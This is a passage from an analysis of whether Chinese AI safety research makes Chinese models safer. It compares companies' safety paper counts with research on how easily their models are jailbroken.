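These trends cover models from several countries, so they can't show how Chinese research affected Chinese models. Such an effect would be hard to isolate anyway, because most of the research is public. For example, Alibaba can use a defence invented by a Berkeley group, and OpenAI can use one from Tsinghua.

Comparing companies also gives reason to doubt that the number of papers is a good guide to how well a company protects its models. According to work by Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI that Labenz cites, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to jailbreak, and Chinese models are easier to jailbreak than Google's or xAI's. Yet Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are among the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. The comparison is imperfect because the article counts stop in 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic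 are much younger than the three Chinese companies and publish some of their research outside journals and preprint servers.

Safety research can improve a model only if the model's developer uses it, and a new attack may make models less safe until developers respond. To find out whether Chinese papers are making Chinese models safer, an analyst would have to trace specific methods from papers into released models and test those models with and without the methods. The system cards that companies such as Tencent have begun to publish could help if they name the methods used.
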